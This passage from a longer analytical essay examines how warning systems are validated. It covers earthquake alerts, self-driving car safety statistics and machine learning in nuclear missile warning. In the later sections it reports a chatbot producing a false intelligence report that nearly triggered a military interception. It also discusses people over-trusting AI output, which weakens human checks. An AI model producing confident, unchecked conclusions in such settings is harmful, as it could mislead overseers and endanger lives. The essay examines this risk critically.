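Even so, the score depends on the definition of failure. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* covers the same dates as Lux and colleagues but counts 12 missed earthquakes, including five whose size the system underestimated.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received phone alerts to take cover. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters, in a story carried by Aletihad, that he knew of no earlier false alert like it. California lawmakers demanded an explanation (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*).

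USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes the false alert to the system misinterpreting data from five stations. Three sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had a faulty seismometer, and a fifth picked up ordinary city noise. Software safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

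This was partly a common-cause failure, because one communications fault affected three of the five stations. Six years of public service had not revealed this combination of faults, even though the system handled real earthquakes throughout.

ShakeAlert's record is weakest for the earthquakes that matter most. Earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude, so a record of 106 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more should include, on average, a third of one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more. Two that size struck California just outside the period that Marty counted. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Performance during the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake Sequence* reports that in July 2019 the system underestimated a magnitude 7.1 earthquake by 0.8 units, a factor of about 16 in energy. People in Los Angeles County should have received an alert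 but did not. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports that in December 2024 the system's first estimate for a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino was only 5.6.

Engineers can partly make up for the shortage of large earthquakes by testing warning systems on artificial ones. *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences* describes tests in which smaller shocks close in time and place to a large earthquake could cause the system to miss it. Such tests reveal weaknesses that years of moderate earthquakes might not, but they don't show how often those weaknesses will affect real warnings.

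### A repair that stopped working

Japan's system has issued public warnings since 2007. At 12:40 p.m. on 16 October 2026, it warned people from Hokkaido to central Japan of strong shaking from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. That would have been the largest ever measured, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). The real earthquake, near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, had a magnitude of 6.9 and released about 30,000 times less energy. The system had forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of the Japanese scale, but the strongest recorded was 1, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes, but it had already disrupted trains.

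The agency had dealt with a similar error six years earlier. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) recounts in *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* that in July 2020 the system overestimated a magnitude 5.8 earthquake as 7.3 and warned much of eastern Japan, where nobody felt any shaking. Engineers found that the calculation had used a station more than 800 kilometres from the supposed epicentre. They changed the software to ignore stations more than 700 kilometres away, tested the change, and planned to put it into service that September.

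In October 2026 this safeguard was not working. According to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*, the agency explained in November that human error during a system update had let distant stations back into the calculation. It also said that a separate programming fault had let the system use one epicentre to calculate the magnitude and another, closer to Japan, to forecast the shaking. A more distant earthquake has to be much larger to produce the same readings, so using its magnitude with the closer epicentre greatly exaggerated the danger.

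The earlier calculations of reliability growth assume that a fault never returns once engineers have fixed it. In Japan, a later update reintroduced a fault, and nobody noticed until the distant Kamchatka earthquake exposed it. The agency has since run data from that earthquake through the corrected system and confirmed that it would no longer trigger a warning. The agency would have to repeat the test after every update to know that the repair still works.

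The false warning also exposed a fault that could have kept a real warning from customers of Docomo, a mobile phone company. They did not receive the alert, and headlines in ケータイ Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026) attribute this to Docomo's system misreading data that differed from earlier data.

### How many miles prove a car safe?

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. This is the 3/T rule with miles in place of years:

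3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

That calculation assumes that nobody dies. RAND also considered cars that do kill people, but 20 percent less often than human drivers, and found that showing the difference would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. A count that averages 43 will reach 54 by chance about one time in twenty, and with fewer miles, chance would hide the difference too often.

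Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to systems that sometimes fail. Earlier versions, designed for equipment such as nuclear protection systems, dealt only with records without failures. In their example, the builders aim for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that they have succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

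A single death raises the first assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor has said only that the cars are probably at least 100 times safer, and the formula uses the least favourable possibility consistent with that, which is that a death is almost impossible in cars that meet this target. One death is then strong evidence that the cars missed it. An assessor who could justify a less extreme assumption would need fewer miles.

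Zhao and colleagues also asked what happens when the company changes the software or moves to another city. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, the new version needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor started with a strong belief about the old version's safety and has only a weaker, indirect belief about the safety of the new one.

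Fleets have now driven far enough to test some of these claims. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025, and its researchers have reported far fewer injury crashes than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. The table gives the distance the 3/T rule requires for each claim if no crash of that kind occurs.

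| Claim | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers for a crash they have once in a million miles | 3 million |
| No worse for a crash they have once in 10 million miles | 30 million |
| No worse for deaths | 275 million |
| Ten times safer for deaths | 2.75 billion |

A hundred million miles is enough to compare a fleet with human drivers on the common kinds of crash. If human drivers would have had 100 such crashes over that distance and the fleet has had 20, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. For deaths, the same distance is little more than a third of what the simplest claim requires, even if there were none. A growing fleet can drive the rest in a few years, whereas a comparable claim about mistaken launches would take 30,000 years. But the result will apply only to the cities where the cars have driven and the software they were running at the time.

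### When experience is enough

Operating experience can validate a system when the relevant events are frequent, people learn the outcomes, conditions stay reasonably stable, and the errors are tolerable. Which events are relevant depends on the claim, so they can be frequent enough for one claim about a system but too rare for another.

| Claim | Relevant experience |
|---|---|
| The hurricane center's two-day forecasts miss by about 50 nautical miles on average | Hundreds of forecasts a year |
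| ShakeAlert detects most moderate earthquakes in California | 114 earthquakes in under five years |
| ShakeAlert quickly recognises the size of a magnitude 7 earthquake | Two, both underestimated |
| American satellites detect missile launches | Frequent tests and some regional attacks |
| A president in a crisis would recognise a false alarm | None known |

The outcome must also be known independently of the system. Hurricane specialists reconstruct a storm's path from more data than the forecasters had, and seismologists check ShakeAlert against a catalogue based on the complete recordings. Missile warning crews also find out whether an alarm was false, but they don't find out what their leaders would have done if the alarm had lasted another five minutes.

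Conditions are never fully stable, but a change does less harm to the evidence if someone can measure it. In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's wind forecasts for two and a half to five days ahead had errors 40 to 50 percent above the average of the previous five years. But the simple baseline model's errors rose by up to 90 percent, which shows that the storms were much harder to predict than usual, and the center's skill stayed near its record level. Nobody has a baseline that would show how much harder a warning system's task is in a nuclear crisis than in an ordinary year.

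People make most technologies reliable by trial and error, so it matters whether the errors are tolerable. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the side of a truck from open road, and its driver died. Such a crash is terrible for those involved, but the loss is limited, and engineers can use what they learn to improve the next version. They may need more than one attempt, since another Tesla drove under a truck trailer in Florida in 2019. An error in a nuclear warning system could start a war that kills billions of people, and there might be nobody left to correct the fault, so the system's designers cannot count on a second trial.

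This also affects how designers set a system's sensitivity. ShakeAlert's threshold for public alerts is below the level at which damage is likely, to allow for earthquakes the system underestimates. A country that launches on warning cannot accept extra warnings so readily, because an unnecessary one might start a war.

Missile warning still allows some trial and error. A false alarm does limited harm if people recognise it in time, and engineers have learned from such alarms, as they did when they changed NORAD's messages in 1980. This experience can improve the sensors, the computers and the duty officers' procedures, but not a leader's decision to fire, because the first error in that decision could leave no chance to learn from it.

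## Machine learning in missile warning

Militaries are starting to use machine learning in the parts of missile warning that experience can improve, such as processing sensor data and assessing alarms. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. This difference affects what engineers can check before the software enters service and how much they can conclude from its operating record afterwards.

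### From sorting signals to advising leaders

American warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.

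In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, invited companies to build a more ambitious system. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, the software should merge radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score, within five seconds of the data arriving and preferably within two. Depending on the use, an analyst would have to approve each step, a person would only supervise, or the alerts would go straight to other machines. The requirements specify figures for speed, but for accuracy only "significant" improvements over existing systems. Peck describes the project mainly as help for missile defence crews, while Agahi discusses it as part of the move towards AI in nuclear early warning.

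Less is public about AI that advises leaders. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in Rautenbach's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022), promised new technology for displaying and analysing data to "improve support for Presidential decision making", without mentioning AI. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. This evidence is weak and does not establish that Anthropic's AI had any part in missile warning.

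The clearest official limit on AI is the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep it out of the launch decision. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states, but such an agreement still allows AI in every earlier step. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry mainly that AI can shape the information reaching leaders who nominally remain in charge. A president who decides alone can still order a mistaken launch if the assessment is false.

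### Learning about an attack that has never happened

To train a classifier, engineers give it examples labeled with the correct answers, such as "missile" or "cloud". They measure its errors and adjust its numerical weights until errors become rare. Then they test it on examples they did not use in training. A large classifier has millions of weights, and nobody can read them as a list of rules. In 1960, engineers could compare the moon's path with the missile path described in their program, but with a learned classifier they would have had no such description.

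Sensors have recorded many launches of older ballistic missiles, which can provide training data. But Rautenbach points out that newer missiles may require simulated data, and that there are no data on a real nuclear missile attack. Messmer adds that few data exist on nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises could misinterpret the signals in a nuclear one.

Testing on simulated attacks does not solve this problem if the training examples came from the same simulator. Suppose a classifier detects three million simulated attacks without a miss. By the 3/n rule, its chance of missing an attack like those is below one in a million. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simulator omits something that would make the classifier miss a real attack, the overall chance of a miss is about 1 in 100, and testing on another three million simulated attacks would not reduce it.

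Past false alarms are also useful training examples, but they mainly help a classifier recognize causes that have already appeared. A classifier trained on everything the Greenland radar had recorded before 5 October 1960 might well have had no echo from the moon in its training data.

The training examples can also reflect the prejudices of the people who produced them. Rautenbach recalls that Amazon abandoned a program for sorting job applications because it favoured men, having learned from past successful candidates, who were mostly men. A classifier trained on officers' judgements of which foreign activities looked threatening could likewise reproduce any excessive suspicion they had of one country's routine exercises.

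The mix of examples affects what a confidence score means. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it gives a reading a score of 99 percent. If the score is accurate for that mix, the reading is 99 times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless event. In peacetime, perhaps one such reading in a million comes from an attack. The probability of an attack is then

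99 / (99 + 999,999) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. If one reading in 100 came from an attack, the same score would mean 50 percent. Engineers can correct the score for a different mix, but, as with any alarm, only by guessing how likely an attack is. An officer with a few minutes to decide might easily take "99 percent" at face value.

Engineers will also want to retrain a classifier as new weapons appear. The Defense Innovation Unit complained that existing tools make it hard to "keep threat models current". But retraining can change the weights the classifier uses for every input, so training it on a new missile might alter how it responds to sunlit clouds. As with any changed system, the old operating record is evidence for the new version only as far as engineers can show that the two behave alike. They can run archived readings through the new version to check that it still handles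 familiar cases, but this doesn't test how it handles readings unlike any in the archive.

### Certainty about unfamiliar inputs

Rautenbach describes classifiers as brittle, meaning that a small departure from their training examples can cause a large error. Graduate students in California trained a program that consistently won Atari video games, but its performance collapsed when they added one or two random pixels to the screen. Rotating the objects in pictures was enough to mislead some of the best image classifiers. These results date from 2019 or earlier, and today's systems are much more capable, so the examples illustrate a kind of failure but don't show how common it is now.

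Such a failure is especially dangerous if the classifier reports its wrong answer with high confidence. A toy classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it uses only the brightness *b* of a spot of infrared light, and that all its training examples had a brightness between 2 and 8. Training has led it to this formula for the probability that the spot is a missile:

1 / (1 + e^(−2(b − 5))).

| Brightness | Similar training examples | Reported probability of a missile |
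|---|---|---|
| 4 | Many | 12% |
| 6 | Many | 88% |
| 8 | A few | 99.8% |
| 50 | None | Over 99.999% |

The classifier assigns its highest missile probability to the spot that least resembles its training examples. In those examples, brighter spots were more often missiles, and the formula extends that pattern to any brightness. A reflection of sunlight could be far brighter than any missile. Real networks are much more complicated, but many end with a similar calculation.

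Engineers can add a separate check that compares each input with the training examples and flags unfamiliar inputs. Agahi similarly proposes that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings to identify faulty equipment. The check would help with a broken sensor or a strange reflection. However, a massed nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar, because no sensor has ever recorded one. If the check flags both errors and attacks, officers have to tell them apart without the classifier's help. If engineers use simulated attacks to make real ones look familiar, the check depends on how realistic the simulations are.

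### Combining tests with operating data

Most current systems use a neural network as their classifier. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) propose a two-step method for using operating experience to validate such a network. Evidence about how engineers built and tested the network provides some initial confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference then updates that confidence as the network operates.

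They measure reliability by the generalisation error, which is the probability that the network gives the wrong answer to an input drawn from the operational profile. If Op(x) is the probability of meeting input x, then

generalisation error = the sum of Op(x) over every x that the network gets wrong.

Zhao and colleagues divide a classifier's error into three parts. The estimation error arises because training may not find the best weights for a network of a given design. The approximation error arises because even the best network of that design may be worse than the best possible classifier. Better training and design can reduce both. The remaining part, the Bayes error, is the error of the best possible classifier, and it is above zero when the same input can have more than one correct answer. If two launches produce identical data, no classifier can tell them apart, however well trained.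 The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 climbed so much like a Trident missile that height and speed alone might not have distinguished the two.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using mathematical proofs of robustness to establish the initial confidence. If all possible inputs are pictured as points on a line, engineers prove that around each tested point there is a stretch of the line on which the network's answer does not change. The network's error rate is at most 0.1 percent if these stretches cover 99.9 percent of the line, the tested answers are correct, and every point is equally likely to occur. The proof software must also work, and the correct answer must be the same throughout each stretch, so the assessor has to state how much confidence these assumptions deserve.

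Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the error is at most 1 in 1,000, and the network is required to fail no more than once in 100 inputs. Under the least favourable assumption, the other 10 percent of the probability lies just above 1 in 100. After *n* inputs without an error, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

| Inputs handled without an error | Confidence |
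|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 300 | 99% |

A classifier that sorts ordinary launches and reflections could soon collect 300 inputs whose correct answers later become known, so the method could validate a claim about everyday false indications. For a claim about recognising a massed attack, *n* is zero, and the confidence stays at 90 percent however long the network operates. All of that confidence has to come from design evidence, which depends on simulated attacks.

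A change in conditions would weaken even the everyday claim. If one input in ten during a crisis fell in the gaps between the proven stretches, the proofs would limit the error only to 10 percent, instead of 0.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a changing operational profile is a major challenge for every argument from past use. They also restrict their framework to networks that stay fixed in operation, and leave continued learning to future work.

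One design that might help uses a simple classifier, small enough for engineers to prove safe, which takes over when the main classifier has low confidence. This would fail in the brightness example, because the main classifier's confidence is highest for the strangest input. The simple classifier would have to check every alarm, including those the main one reports as certain.

### Uncertain data for people and machines

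The German computer scientists Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann raise a more general objection, which would apply even to perfect software. In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (2021), they argue that data about a possible attack are uncertain, vague and incomplete, whether a person or a machine interprets them.

They explain these terms with everyday examples. It is uncertain whether a car's owner is the person driving it, because somebody may have borrowed it. "A heavy car uses a lot of fuel" is vague, because "heavy" and "a lot" have no exact limits. Anyone with incomplete information about a bird will assume that it can fly, which is wrong if it is an ostrich. AI researchers have methods for reasoning with all three kinds of information, but the conclusions are only probable. A machine can check its conclusions for contradictions, but it cannot detect a false conclusion that contradicts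 nothing.

Bläsius and Siekmann expect the data to become less certain. Sensors will have more drones, satellites and debris to misidentify, steerable missiles may avoid some sensors, and electronic warfare may hide an attacker from others. More computing power cannot replace missing measurements.

A machine also needs to take account of politics. Bläsius and Siekmann argue that if it ignores the political situation, its false alarms will be dangerous even in peacetime, when people would normally doubt them. If it includes the political situation, it has to rely on information even less certain than the sensor data. In 2018 the German military started a project called Preview to predict crises and wars from news, trade figures, social media and secret intelligence. Bläsius and Siekmann found no sign that it was connected with nuclear warning, but they worry that officials assessing an alarm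 might consult such a system. If it predicted war, they might treat the prediction as confirmation of the alarm, even though political tension alone can produce such a prediction.

Bläsius and Siekmann accept that people can also judge badly, and they give an example. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani with a drone, and a few days later Iran attacked American positions in Iraq. Shortly afterwards, an Iranian air defence crew that was expecting an American attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner, apparently believing that it might be a cruise missile. Bläsius and Siekmann suggest that a machine might have done better, because the size of the radar signal was probably evidence against a cruise missile and a machine might have had time to check flight plans.

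Their opposite example is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which they think a machine might have classified as real. Both claims are guesses, since nobody has run a machine on the data from either event. In the Iranian case, the machine's performance would also depend on what its designers included. A machine that gave great weight to the expected American attack might have made the same mistake as the crew, and one without flight plans would have lost part of its advantage.

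Bläsius and Siekmann conclude that launching on warning is unacceptable whether people, machines or both make the decision. This does not follow from the uncertainty of the data alone, because leaders often have to act on uncertain data. It also requires the judgement that no benefit of launching early could justify the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Someone who thinks that being able to launch on warning prevents attacks could accept everything they say about data and still want to keep that option.

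### Fewer false alarms or more time

The best argument for machine learning is that it could remove false alarms before anyone has to assess them. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. American computers were already doing this in 1980, but a trained classifier might detect differences that nobody had thought to specify. Software could also detect when a sensor was behaving differently from neighbouring ones. That might have helped in June 1980, although a conventional error check on the messages would have been enough.

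Rautenbach adds that software feels no fear or anger, which could be valuable in a crisis. Messmer thinks faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a confrontation.

Machine learning could save a useful amount of time. By Blair's account, the protocol gave crews three minutes to assess an alarm. If software did this in a few seconds and people accepted the result, a president with ten minutes to decide would have almost thirteen. But software cannot make a radar in Greenland detect a missile before the missile rises above the horizon, so a president who wants radar confirmation of a satellite warning would still have to wait for it.

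Faster assessment might also fail to give the president more time to deliberate. Commanders who know that assessment takes seconds may plan to present options sooner, or an adversary may fear a faster launch and prepare for one. Rautenbach therefore recommends lengthening decision times through policy, by moving away from launch on warning or keeping land-based missiles at lower readiness. This would give people time to examine the software's output.

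### Whether people check the machine

Keeping a person in charge is a safeguard only if that person can find the machine's mistakes. Bläsius and Siekmann think this is practically impossible in a few minutes, because an automatic classification may depend on hundreds of features. Even if the software listed them, nobody could check them in time, so the officer could usually do little but believe the result.

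More accurate software might also make people less careful. Suppose a system produces ten serious false alarms a year and officers fail to recognise 1 percent of them as false, so an average of 0.1 a year get past them. New software cuts the number of false alarms to one a year, but officers trust it and fail to recognise 10 percent, which leaves the average at 0.1. If they fail to recognise 20 percent, the average rises to 0.2, twice the rate with the old software.

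Some evidence suggests that this kind of trust is common. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people using AI chatbots spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The finding concerns chatbot use in general and does not include a failure rate for trained officers with a few minutes to decide. Messmer cites a military case from 2003, when the American Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft despite having human operators.

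A closer example comes from the war with Iran in spring 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials checked the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

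An analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which military officials are used to trusting. One of Lillis and Cohen's sources said the report "almost started a war".

The account depends on anonymous sources, four of whom described the plans to intercept the ship, and the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment. If it is right, people caught the error before anyone boarded, which is some evidence that human checks work. But they caught it very late, and intercepting a ship allows far more time than responding to a missile. The standard format may also have removed clues that something was wrong. Officers in June 1980 could compare several displays, but a reader of the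 2026 report received a single conclusion that did not show which evidence was contradictory or missing.

Agahi also cites the American strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the dangers of unverified AI assessments. This example is weaker evidence, because Albergotti reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026).

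Accurate advice can influence a decision too. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike could end sooner. Among people told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. When participants then considered both strikes together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent. The smaller strike apparently looked acceptable beside the larger. Software that prepares options for a president could have a similar effect if it showed certain options together, even if every casualty estimate were correct.

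### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well a country's nuclear systems prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) calls for all nuclear-armed states to include AI in such reviews. Williams thinks AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that people can adequately test and validate the technology. She also warns that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the technology.

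Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is in use. This may take more than listing the software in a command post, because an alarm assessment can depend on intelligence that somebody elsewhere prepared with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen's sources said that different parts of the US government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the output. Reviewers could trace a sample of past assessments back to the original data and note each point where software selected, merged or rewrote information. They could also check whether satellite and radar assessments that are supposed to be independent came from the same model.

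Testing human judgement is easier than inferring it from a job description. Reviewers could plant errors in the AI assessments that crews receive during exercises and count how many the crews find within the time limit. If the crews found all of 300 planted errors, the miss rate under those conditions would be below 1 in 100 by the 3/n rule. Twenty crews that each received one planted error a month would complete the test in 15 months. The exercises would also need to include correct warnings, since otherwise a crew that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

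Crews that expect planted errors will probably be more suspicious than usual, so the result could be too favourable. Reviewers also could not put a president through hundreds of trials. The planted errors would have to stay on equipment not connected to the live displays, or the review could cause a false alarm.
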